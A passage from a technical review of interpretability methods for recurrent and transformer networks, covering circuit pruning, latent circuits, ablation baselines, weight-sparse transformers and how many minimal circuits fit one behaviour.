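A list of directions does not say how the quantities they represent affect one another. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, look for a small circuit whose activity, spread over the units of the large network, reproduces what those units do. If y is the activity of the large network and x that of the small one, they require

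y ≈ Qx

dx/dt = −x + ReLU(w x + v u)

The columns of Q are perpendicular patterns of unit activity, one for each node of the small circuit. The matrix w holds the connections between nodes, and v carries the task input u. Fitting adjusts Q, w, v and a readout until the circuit matches both the recorded activity and the correct task output.

In one study, a network of 50 units learned to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The researchers then fitted a smaller circuit to the network's activity. They chose its size in advance, giving it eight nodes, one for each of the six inputs and two choices. The fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on new trials. In this circuit, each stimulus node excites the matching choice node, and each cue node inhibits the stimulus nodes that are irrelevant under that cue.

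Langdon and Engel also tested the circuit against the network's weights, because a good fit does not prove that the large network works this way. If the circuit is right, QᵀWQ should be close to w. The two sets of connections had a correlation of 0.89, although they had fitted the circuit using only the network's activity.

They then intervened on the large network's weights. Changing the latent circuit's connection from node j to node i by δ corresponds to adding δ qᵢqⱼᵀ to W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are columns of Q. This can alter all 2,500 weights slightly. When they weakened the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes in this way, colour began to influence the large network's decisions about motion, as predicted from the latent circuit. A single connection in the latent circuit can thus correspond to a pattern across the whole weight matrix, which no mask could isolate.

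The interactions between nodes affect which patterns the method finds. A linear decoder, which only finds a direction that correlates with the stimulus, detected a strong motion signal even when motion was irrelevant. But the same network suppressed this signal along the latent circuit's motion axis. Langdon and Engel's interventions suggest that the decoder had picked up activity with little influence on behaviour.

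### Changing the basis

Sometimes a dense network becomes sparse in other coordinates. Take two linear units that both add up their inputs:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t) + u(t)

Deleting any one of the four recurrent connections makes the running total decay, so the network is irreducible. If we describe the network by the average s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ instead, the rules become s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t) and d(t+1) = 0, which leaves one connection, from s to itself.

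In a linear network, replacing the state h with Ah changes the recurrent weights from W to AWA⁻¹ and leaves the output the same if the input and output weights change to match. This change of coordinates preserves the rank of W, and a matrix of rank r has at least r non-zero entries. A 100-unit delay line therefore needs at least 99 recurrent connections in every basis, while a rank-one network can be reduced to a single one.

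Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, use this freedom to turn recurrent networks into Python programs. They search for the smallest architecture that performs a task perfectly on test examples. Where the update is linear, they change the basis to bring W into Jordan normal form, in which every non-zero entry is on the diagonal or just above it, except that pairs of complex eigenvalues become small blocks. They then simplify the input weights and biases, and round any number within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

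The next step converts the continuous states into discrete ones. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which stand for the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. In other networks, the states lie on a stretched and shifted integer grid. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once every state has a label, the network is a lookup table, and the method searches for the shortest formula that reproduces it.

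The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo had failed to solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so extraction failed on nearly half of the tasks even though a correct network was available for each.

Most pruned networks do not have this freedom, because tanh and ReLU act on each unit separately. After a general change of basis, the nonlinearity would act on mixtures of units, and the network would no longer be of the same kind. ReLU allows the rescaling that ARC used, but not mixing. Units are therefore a less arbitrary choice of coordinates in these networks than in linear ones, which is a reason to prune in terms of units even when the activity follows only a few directions.

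### Using fewer units

Deleting a unit removes its connections and also one number from the network's state. Yadav and Stender deleted units from their reservoirs one at a time, retraining the readout after each deletion, and stopped after five consecutive deletions without improvement or when 15 units remained. Their smallest successful network had 20 of the original 50 units. Its task was to multiply the current input by one from about ten steps earlier. An exact linear memory for this would need roughly ten dimensions, so the reservoir could not have shrunk to one or two units without a more intricate code.

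The retrained readout can reconstruct a missing unit's signal by combining the others, so a harmless deletion shows only that the unit is replaceable. Yadav and Stender also chose each deletion by its error on the test data and reported the error on the same data. Part of the improvement over the unpruned reservoirs may therefore come from choosing deletions that happened to suit that data.

Alternatively, one can train a very small network from the start. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted networks of gated units to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. Networks with two units best predicted the choices of monkeys picking between two options whose payoffs sometimes swapped, and networks with four units did best for mice on a harder task. In the human tasks, which had more options,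 networks with 5 to 20 units did best.

When a network has one unit, a graph can show its whole strategy. The horizontal axis shows the current preference between two options, as the logarithm of their odds, and the vertical axis shows how much that preference changes after a trial. Each combination of choice and outcome gives one curve, and the preference is stable where the curve crosses zero from above. For one monkey, unrewarded choices moved the preference back towards indifference.

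In a two-unit network, an unrewarded choice made the value of the chosen option drift towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. The standard models lacked this rule. When Ji-An and colleagues added it to an ordinary learning model, that model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

These tiny networks have only one or two gated units but 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in most of the classical models. They needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform those models. Training a large network on many subjects, then training a tiny one to match its predictions for a single subject, reduced the requirement for one mouse from 3,000 trials to 350. Because the tiny network is trained only to match the large one's predictions, its internal workings may differ.

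The same kind of graph can help interpret a larger network without shrinking it. Ji-An and colleagues trained one to earn rewards on a two-stage choice task, and its graph resembled that of a one-variable model that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But the same preference could lead to several slightly different changes in preference, which appeared as parallel curves. The network's state therefore included some trace of earlier trials in addition to its current preference.

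### Which quantity to make small

| Approach | What it makes small | What can remain large | Where it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning connections | Number of connections | Number of dimensions | Networks with specific routes between units, such as delay lines |
| Low-rank fits, operative dimensions | Number of dimensions | Units and connections | Dense networks whose activity follows few directions |
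| Latent circuits | Number of interacting variables | Weights behind each arrow | Tasks with known inputs and choices, including brain recordings |
| Basis change and program extraction | Length of the program | Search needed to find it | Exact tasks on bits or integers |
| Deleting units | Number of units | Connections per unit | Reservoirs and other networks with a cheaply retrained readout |
| Tiny trained networks | Number of units | Complexity of each unit | Behaviour whose internal cause is out of reach |

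A researcher who does not know which kind of network they have can test it by removing directions and connections separately. If the network still performs well without most of its directions but fails when a few connections are removed, the detailed wiring probably matters only because it produces those few remaining directions, and a latent circuit or low-rank fit is the better tool. The mask is worth interpreting if the network needs most of its directions but only a few of its connections. Removing connections at random and rescaling the rest is a useful control for any mask. When this works about as well as pruning by importance score, as it nearly did against magnitude pruning on the Mod-Cog tasks, there is little reason to interpret which connections the score kept.

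## Whether the pruned network explains the original

A pruned network that does its task can support three claims about the original network, each of which needs its own evidence. The weakest is that a network this small can do the task. A stronger claim is that the original contains the small network, meaning that the surviving connections do the task at their original strengths. The strongest is that the original uses those connections to do the task.

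| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A network this small can do the task | The pruned network passes the test, with or without retraining |
| The original contains the small network | It passes without retraining, and the same search does much worse on an untrained network |
| The original does the task by means of it | Deleting the same parts from the full network destroys the behaviour, the surviving units behave as they did before pruning, and the small network correctly predicts what the original does on new inputs |

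Even a part that passes most of these tests may not be the whole mechanism. For example, suppose a network has three bit-storing units like those in the first section, with the readout y = x₁ − x₂ + x₃. After a positive pulse, all three units settle near 0.96, so y is also about 0.96. Unit 1 alone gives the same output, so it is sufficient. Deleting it from the full network brings the output to 0, so it is also necessary, and its activity is the same in the full and pruned networks. But unit 3 passes the same tests, and silencing unit 2 doubles the output, which would not happen if the network stored the bit in unit 1 alone.

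### What retraining changes

Retraining can give a pruned network a mechanism that the original never had. The two tanh units described earlier need the weak connections between them to hold a bit at about 0.5 or −0.5, and magnitude pruning removes those connections. If retraining then raises each self-loop from 0.9 to 1.1, both units settle at the same values as before, so the output and the stored activity match the original exactly, but each unit now holds the bit without input from the other.

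If an unusual input leaves the units at 0.5 and −0.2, the original pair settles at a shared value of 0.5 because the stronger unit overrides the weaker one, but the retrained units settle at 0.5 and −0.5. Someone who tested only ordinary trials would miss this difference and describe the original's memory wrongly.

A simple precaution is to apply the final mask to the original network's trained weights and test the result. If it fails, pruning has shown only that a network with this wiring can learn the task. Geometric pruning resets the weights to their starting values after every cut, so its final networks provide little evidence about what the trained original contained.

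Pruning with retraining can also improve a network, as it did for Giles and Omlin. *Pruning recurrent neural networks replicates adolescent changes in working memory and reinforcement learning* (Averbeck, 2022) used pruning to model adolescence, when the cortex loses many excitatory synapses while working memory improves. Averbeck trained recurrent networks on a working-memory task and a reward-learning task, then removed weak connections in steps, retraining the networks along the way. The pruned networks resisted distraction better and estimated rewards more accurately in a noisy environment, but they learned some new tasks more slowly. The removed connections had apparently helped the networks learn, which could not be seen from their scores on the trained tasks.

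A later paper, *Structural synaptogenesis superior to functional modulation in a pruning-based recurrent network model*, uses pruning to damage a recurrent model of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Removing 60% of the weights was enough to impair set shifting, the ability to switch to a new rule. This pruning preferentially removed weak connections that had recently mattered little for learning. Removing 95% of the weights based on size alone acted more like an extreme lesion.

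To separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining, researchers need to give a copy of the original network the same extra training without pruning it. Zhang (2026) used this control with image classifiers in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. For each class of image, Zhang looked for a small circuit of nodes (single activations or parts of attention heads) that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. In the original model, these circuits contained 15% of the nodes on average. Retraining alone enlarged them by 0.24 percentage points. Pruning 70% of the weights before retraining made the weights more modular but enlarged the circuits by a further 0.58 points. On several other measures of interpretability, retraining alone changed the model about as much as pruning did.

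Zhang also tested the circuits by pruning 70% of the weights and then restoring some of those that had been inside one class's original circuit. This reversed most of the damage to that class, and far more of it than restoring the same number of weights from outside the circuit. Because the network was not retrained, the test links the circuit to the original model.

### Zero, average or borrowed values

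Replacing a removed unit's activity with zero, with its average or with its value on some other input can lead to different circuits.

Suppose unit c has an activity of 1 on every trial, and another unit computes ReLU(u + c − 1.5), which is positive when u is 1 and zero when u is 0. Setting c to zero keeps the second unit from ever switching on, so the circuit has to include c, but setting c to its average activity changes nothing, so the circuit leaves c out.

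Replacing pruned signals with zero can also make a circuit look better than it should. Suppose a network's task is to report the sign of s, which is 1 or −1, and its output is 0.2s + c, where c is a constant greater than 0.2. The output is always positive, so the network is wrong whenever s is −1. Replacing c with zero leaves 0.2s, which always has the right sign, while replacing c with its average changes nothing. A search that uses zeros can therefore correct a network's biases by deleting certain constant signals.

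Setting a weight wᵢⱼ to zero in a recurrent network raises the same problem. One can replace the lost signal with its average by adding wᵢⱼ times the average activity of unit j to the bias of unit i. One must also choose whether to average over the whole trial or separately at each time step. If a unit acts as a clock, rising from 0 to 1 in the same way on every trial, the step-by-step average reproduces its activity exactly, so the unit never appears in the circuit. Averaging over the whole trial instead holds the unit at 0.5, and a timing task will then fail unless the circuit includes that unit.

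Replacing a unit's activity with its activity on another input has the advantage of using a value the unit actually takes. But if the two inputs share a feature, the swap leaves that feature intact. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must track whether a variable in a program is a set or a string. The two versions of each program use the same variable name, so swapping activities between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

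Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared replacing a connection's value with zero and replacing it with a value borrowed from another input. Their method, ACDC, works backwards from a model's output and removes each connection whose replacement barely changes the prediction. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with borrowed values but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. Conmy and colleagues still preferred borrowed values in general, because zeros can push a model into states it never normally reaches. A circuit is therefore more convincing if it holds up under several kinds of replacement.

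### Masks that create a function

Pruning can also produce a behaviour that the original network does not have. Without unit 3, the example network at the start of this section has the output y = x₁ − x₂, which is always zero because the two stored values cancel. Deleting unit 2 from this network leaves y = x₁, so the pruned network functions as a memory.

Pruning can also give a large network an ability it lacked. Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, applied pruning masks to untrained networks with random weights. With a well-chosen mask, which they called a supermask, a network recognised nearly 40% of handwritten digits, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

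Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for better masks by giving each connection a score and using only the connections in each layer with the highest scores. At each step the score s of the connection from unit u to unit v changes according to

s ← s − α (∂L/∂I_v) w z_u

Here L is the loss, I_v is the total input to unit v, w is the fixed weight, z_u is the activity of unit u and α sets the step size. The score rises when the connection's signal pushes unit v in the direction that reduces the loss. Training also updates the scores of connections outside the mask, so those connections can return later. It selects which connections to use but never changes their weights. In a large random image classifier, Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork that matched a larger trained network on ImageNet, a standard collection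 of photographs. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applies the same kind of search to transformers.

Their explanation is that a large network has an enormous number of subnetworks. If each one works with probability q and there are S of them, the chance that none works is roughly (1 − q)^S. Even if q were only 10⁻²⁸, one would expect about a hundred of the 10³⁰ subnetworks of a 100-connection network to work. (The calculation treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights.)

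How seriously this threatens an interpretation depends on how the researcher chose the mask. There are about 2²⁸⁶⁰ ways to keep 500 of 10,000 connections, so a search that selects masks by performance has a lot of freedom to fit the task. One-shot magnitude pruning does not use task performance and produces only one mask at each level of sparsity, so a working mask found that way is much less likely to be an artifact of the search.

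For learned masks, one control is to run the same search on an untrained network with the same architecture and a similar distribution of weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is a stricter control because it keeps their sizes and signs but destroys their arrangement. The comparison should hold the number of connections and the search effort fixed. If the trained network needs 10 connections to reach a given accuracy and the shuffled one needs 1,000, training has put something useful in the arrangement of the weights. If both need about the same number, the mask is mostly a product of the search. Even a clear difference supports only the claim that the original network contains the circuit, because the network might do the task another way.

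### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-documented attempt to test extracted circuits. Their models are transformers, which use attention to access earlier tokens (words or pieces of text) instead of carrying a recurrent state forward, but the tests would apply equally well to recurrent networks.

Researchers trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping gradually fewer entries over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

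To find a circuit, the method learned a mask over the model's nodes, which include single neurons and attention channels. It minimised the task loss and the number of nodes together, and fixed each removed node at its average activity. The surviving weights kept their trained values, although a final step adjusted the scale and offset of the outputs. The target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the correct answer. Among models that predicted ordinary text equally well, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of the dense models.

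Gao and colleagues also deleted the circuits from the full models, which badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the nine connections as necessary. But the deletion test removes whole nodes with all their connections, so it supports a claim about the nodes more directly than one about those nine connections.

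The paper's most persuasive evidence is a prediction about new inputs. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all preceding tokens, and produces two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the depth of nesting. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, while two in 40 give 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

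The unpruned model did make this mistake, and its errors tracked the strength of the averaged signal. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability too. This suggests that the dense models also use some kind of average, although another mechanism could fail in the same way.

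Two attention layers wrote almost the same signal, so Gao and colleagues edited the circuit diagram by hand, removing one layer and strengthening the other. To check that the second layer was redundant, they replaced its signal in the full model with a scaled copy of the first layer's. This raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the signal to zero.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the frontier. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

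Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary. As with latent circuits, the intervention shows that the translated change influences the dense model, but not that the rest of the sparse circuit has a counterpart there.

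### Circuits that work for the wrong reason

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than the dense one. These circuits looked easy to read, but several misrepresented the original model.

Drori first gave the search a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task took more nodes, and the circuit may well have used a gender signal that the model had learned. But the model had never learned to connect that signal with "is" and "when", so the mask must have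 created the connection.

Other circuits did not match the original model's internal activity. In one, a node that responded to men's names before pruning responded to women's names afterward. In another, the original model used attention to find the name in the sentence, while the pruned version attended equally to every word and relied on nodes that were almost inactive except at names.

The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new inputs. In one task, the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first of two people in a sentence, and every example used for pruning paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target on the pruning examples. When both people had the same gender, the original model still gave the correct pronoun an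 average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave it almost none, so they relied on a shortcut that the original did not use.

Part of the problem may be layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activity to a standard size. When pruning removes most of the activity, this step amplifies what remains, so a few weak signals can have the same effect as many. Fixing the scale at the original model's values led to larger circuits. It improved generalisation in Drori's larger model but worsened it in a smaller one. Zhang found that the amplification made the most heavily pruned models appear to have smaller circuits, and so prevented it when comparing image classifiers.

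Drori's results do not show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, since the models and tasks were different. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits, and later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. The criticism concerns how circuits are extracted and leaves open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. In a reply to Drori, one researcher proposed removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unwanted nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination of deletions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest existing standard, under which a circuit must still work when the removed nodes take any values that occur in training.

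Circuits from dense language models can be just as narrow. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits extracted using one sentence pattern often worked less well on other patterns for the same task.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search for a mask in a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passed the test if restoring it only where the rule applied undid most of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid little. On new text, about 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This result supports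 sparse training without relying on extracted circuits. However, most of the weights failed, and a rule about when a weight matters does not explain what it contributes.

### Circuits in recurrent language models

In Mamba and similar language models, researchers have mostly looked for circuits in the unrolled graph, where they can keep a connection at one token and remove it at another. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters. Given a sentence that introduces three people and a second in which two of them give something away, the model must name the third as the recipient. The full model is right about 96% of the time.

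Researchers estimated the importance of each connection between layers from gradients, then searched for the smallest set that kept accuracy at or above 85%. They replaced the activity in the removed connections with activity from a sentence containing a different name. Further pruning within the layers produced a circuit with 88% accuracy on new examples. In another version, they scored each connection separately at every token. Layer 39 was a bottleneck, and nearly all its useful output went to the final token. Removing its output at all other tokens, which no mask on the recurrent weights could do, lowered the circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

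Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also intervened in the full model. Layer 39 appeared to hold each name at the token after it. When they subtracted the average activity for one name there and added the average for another, the model switched to the new name more than 95% of the time. This result is stronger evidence than the circuit's accuracy that the model uses the layer. But the token-by-token circuit applies only to sentences with names in the same places, so it can't run on other text as a smaller Mamba model could.

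*Towards Universality* (2024) takes a similar approach to a simpler behaviour. If a text contains A followed by B and later repeats A, the model should predict B again. The paper replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with the state from a text in which a different token had followed the first A. This had a large effect at layer 17, a smaller one at layer 20 and little in most other layers. The recurrent state at layer 17 therefore carries much of the information between the two occurrences of A.

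In larger models, a part can be necessary without being the only important one. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. These models divide their recurrent state among heads, each with a gate that controls how strongly a new token overwrites what the head has stored. Jiang and Zhang selected the heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of a text. When they silenced these heads in the largest model, its score on retrieving a fact from a long passage fell from 30 out of 30 to zero. A second set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect on predictions near the start of a text.

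The result also depended on the point of intervention. Changing the gate signal used to identify the heads altered the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the same heads' output altered it by 1.5 to 7.3. The heads matter, but apparently not because of their gate response.

All three studies work with whole layers, heads or recurrent states, which are much coarser units than individual weights. Tuo and Wang pruned individual recurrent parameters in a Mamba model the same size as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's, but their aim was to make the model smaller. Nobody appears to have pruned the recurrent weights of such a model down to those needed for one behaviour and then tested that circuit in the full model.

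## How many minimal networks fit the same behaviour

Two researchers who prune networks for the same task can end up with different wirings. A single trained network may contain several subnetworks that each do the task, as the two-unit memory does. Training may also produce networks that do the task in different ways. Pruning one network repeatedly can reveal its different subnetworks, but researchers have to train more networks to see how solutions vary from one network to another.

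### Counting the circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests of a circuit rule out all but one explanation. If so, that explanation is identifiable, a term from statistics for a quantity that the data can determine uniquely. The researchers trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, then ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly.

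They next interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates. For each unit, they searched for every way to divide its activity into "on" and "off" that made it behave as a gate acting on the units before it. The average circuit had about 536 such interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two logical formulas for XOR and searching for units that carried out the steps. To test a match, they copied a unit's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed this test perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to assign their steps to units.

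Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse description and a detailed one can therefore both be right, but an explanation that locates the memory in unit 1 is incompatible with one that locates it in unit 2.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates.

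### What irreducibility would remove

The 85 circuits include the full network, which contains all the others. Requiring circuits to be irreducible would exclude the full network and any other circuit with an unnecessary part. Méloux and colleagues did not report how many would remain, but they found that preferring sparse circuits still left more than one explanation.

Requiring circuits to be irreducible also doesn't reduce the number of interpretations of each circuit, though some of these interpretations result from the method of counting. One circuit in another XOR network has 24 interpretations in all. One of its units has three levels of activity, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are on. The unit counts as NAND (off only when both inputs are on) or NOR (on only when both inputs are off), depending on where the three levels are divided into on and off. Other interpretations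 differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of signals that never occurs. Merging those leaves six interpretations, which differ only in how they divide three-level activities in two. If the description kept all three levels, there would be only one interpretation. It is unknown how much the counts for other circuits would shrink in this way.

The existence of several circuits is harder to dismiss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which units A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Either unit alone is an irreducible circuit, as in the two-unit memory. Swapping the units leaves the network unchanged, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

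We can distinguish these circuits by forcing individual units on. If we force A on, the full network's output stays on regardless of the input. The circuit with only B wrongly predicts that the output will still follow the input, and the circuit with only A makes the same error when we force B on. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. This stricter test therefore identifies a single circuit, but it is the larger one, which pruning would have reduced.

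### Larger networks and recurrent ones

We can't enumerate every subnetwork of a large network, but we can still expect more than one to fit the behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same output. Suppose a readout adds 40 contributions, each between 0 and 1. Keeping some and dropping the rest gives about a trillion possible subsets, but all their totals lie between 0 and 40. If we divide that range into 4,000 intervals of 0.01, each contains the totals of 275 million subsets on average.

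But that calculation covers only one input. Each additional test input adds another total to match, and with four inputs there are already more combinations of steps than subsets. A large network has far more than 40 parts, but a demanding set of tests still narrows the choice of subsets considerably.

Experiments on language models are consistent with this. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a circuit study would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. Replacing activity with zero also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing it with activity from other inputs.

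For recurrent networks, the most direct evidence comes from a simulation of fly walking. Its wiring comes from a map of the fly's nervous system, not from training. An earlier team had pruned the network from 4,604 neurons to 148: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues repeated the search with seven random seeds in *ApproxBrain* (2026). Three runs found the published circuit, two found a circuit of the same size with one interneuron different, and two got stuck at 319 and 4,046 neurons.

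The number of circuits that passed depended on how far the walking rhythm score, which runs from 0 to 1, was allowed to drop. When the limit was an average drop of 0.05, the published circuit was the only one of its size found to pass. When the limit was 0.10, at least three circuits of 148 or 149 neurons passed. Removing any one of the published circuit's three interneurons abolished the rhythm, but this does not show that each is necessary in the full network, which contains a partial substitute for one of them.

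Nobody appears to have tested every subnetwork of a trained recurrent network. This would be easy for a network of four units, which has 16 possible recurrent connections and therefore 65,536 masks. Few or many of these subnetworks could reproduce the original behaviour. A recurrent mask has to work at every time step, and small errors can build up, so some subnetworks that would pass a one-step test will fail. But attractors correct small errors, so a stored bit may survive many different cuts.

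### Networks trained on the same task

Researchers have studied differences between trained recurrent networks more thoroughly. *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size* (2019) reported that small networks can solve the same task with different dynamics. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues measured how much such networks vary, which they call solution degeneracy, and studied what changes it.

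The comparison covered 3,400 trained networks, 50 for each combination of task and settings. The four tasks were to remember the latest pulse on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, and track a position from speed and direction. Within each task, training stopped at the same low error, so that differences in performance would not distort the comparison.

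To measure variety in behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or of the delay, in the comparison task) and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a matrix A that predicts the next state from recent ones. For weights, they used the recurrent matrix W. The distances between two networks were

dynamics: the minimum over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

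weights: the minimum over P of ‖W₁ − Pᵀ W₂ P‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C can be any rotation or reflection, and P can be any renumbering of the units, because their numbering does not affect what a network does. As a check, the team compared two samples of activity from the same network. These distances were about a tenth of those between different networks, so the differences in dynamics were well above the noise.

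| What increased | Variety in behaviour | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| Feature learning | Rose | Fell | Rose |
| Network size | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | Fell | Fell | Fell |

Extra channels, longer delays or an additional output made the tasks more complex. Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on its initial random patterns. The effects on dynamics and weights also held when networks learned to predict a chaotic system.

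### Similar dynamics, different weights

The finding most relevant to pruning is that as tasks became harder, the networks' dynamics became more alike while their weights became less alike. A harder task can require a more specific arrangement of attractors. For example, remembering three independent bits takes eight stable states, and remembering eight bits takes 256. Every successful network must have something like this arrangement, but many weight matrices can produce it.

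*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, offers two reasons why networks' weights end up further apart on harder tasks. The solutions to a harder task may lie further apart in weight space. Harder tasks also require more feature learning, so each network's weights move further from their random starting point.

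Pruning acts on the weights, which differed more between networks as tasks became harder. A loop that survives pruning in one network may therefore be specific to that network, even if all 50 have nearly the same dynamics. But Huang and colleagues did not prune any networks, and they measured distance between weights rather than between wirings.

The distance between two networks depends on the size of their weights. Doubling every weight in both networks doubles the distance, although the wiring is unchanged, so larger weights could account for part of the rise on harder tasks. A sparsity penalty shrinks weights, which brings two matrices closer even when their remaining connections are in different places, but this shrinkage could not explain why behaviour also became more consistent. For networks of different sizes, the team divided the distance by the number of parameters. With this correction,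 even unrelated random networks would appear about half as far apart, or less, at 256 units as at 64.

The distance also treats some equivalent networks as different. In a tanh network, reversing the sign of a unit's activity, its bias and its connections with the input, the readout and other units leaves the output exactly the same. Renumbering the units does not undo this change. The two versions have identical masks, so wirings might agree more across networks than the weight distances suggest. Comparing the masks directly would test this.

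Networks trained on the same task can also share a feature because training favours it, even if the task does not require it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) discusses cases in which networks trained on the same task collapse to effectively the same simple solution. In one, a large set of networks trained on a context-dependent decision task covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings.

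The penalty used in training can have the same effect. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a simple model of stimulus memory. Penalising the weights favours a rank-one solution, while penalising activity favours a high-rank one that spreads the stimulus over many patterns of activity. Fifty networks trained with the same weight penalty might therefore all reach the same solution, yet provide little evidence about networks trained without it.

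### Choosing between explanations

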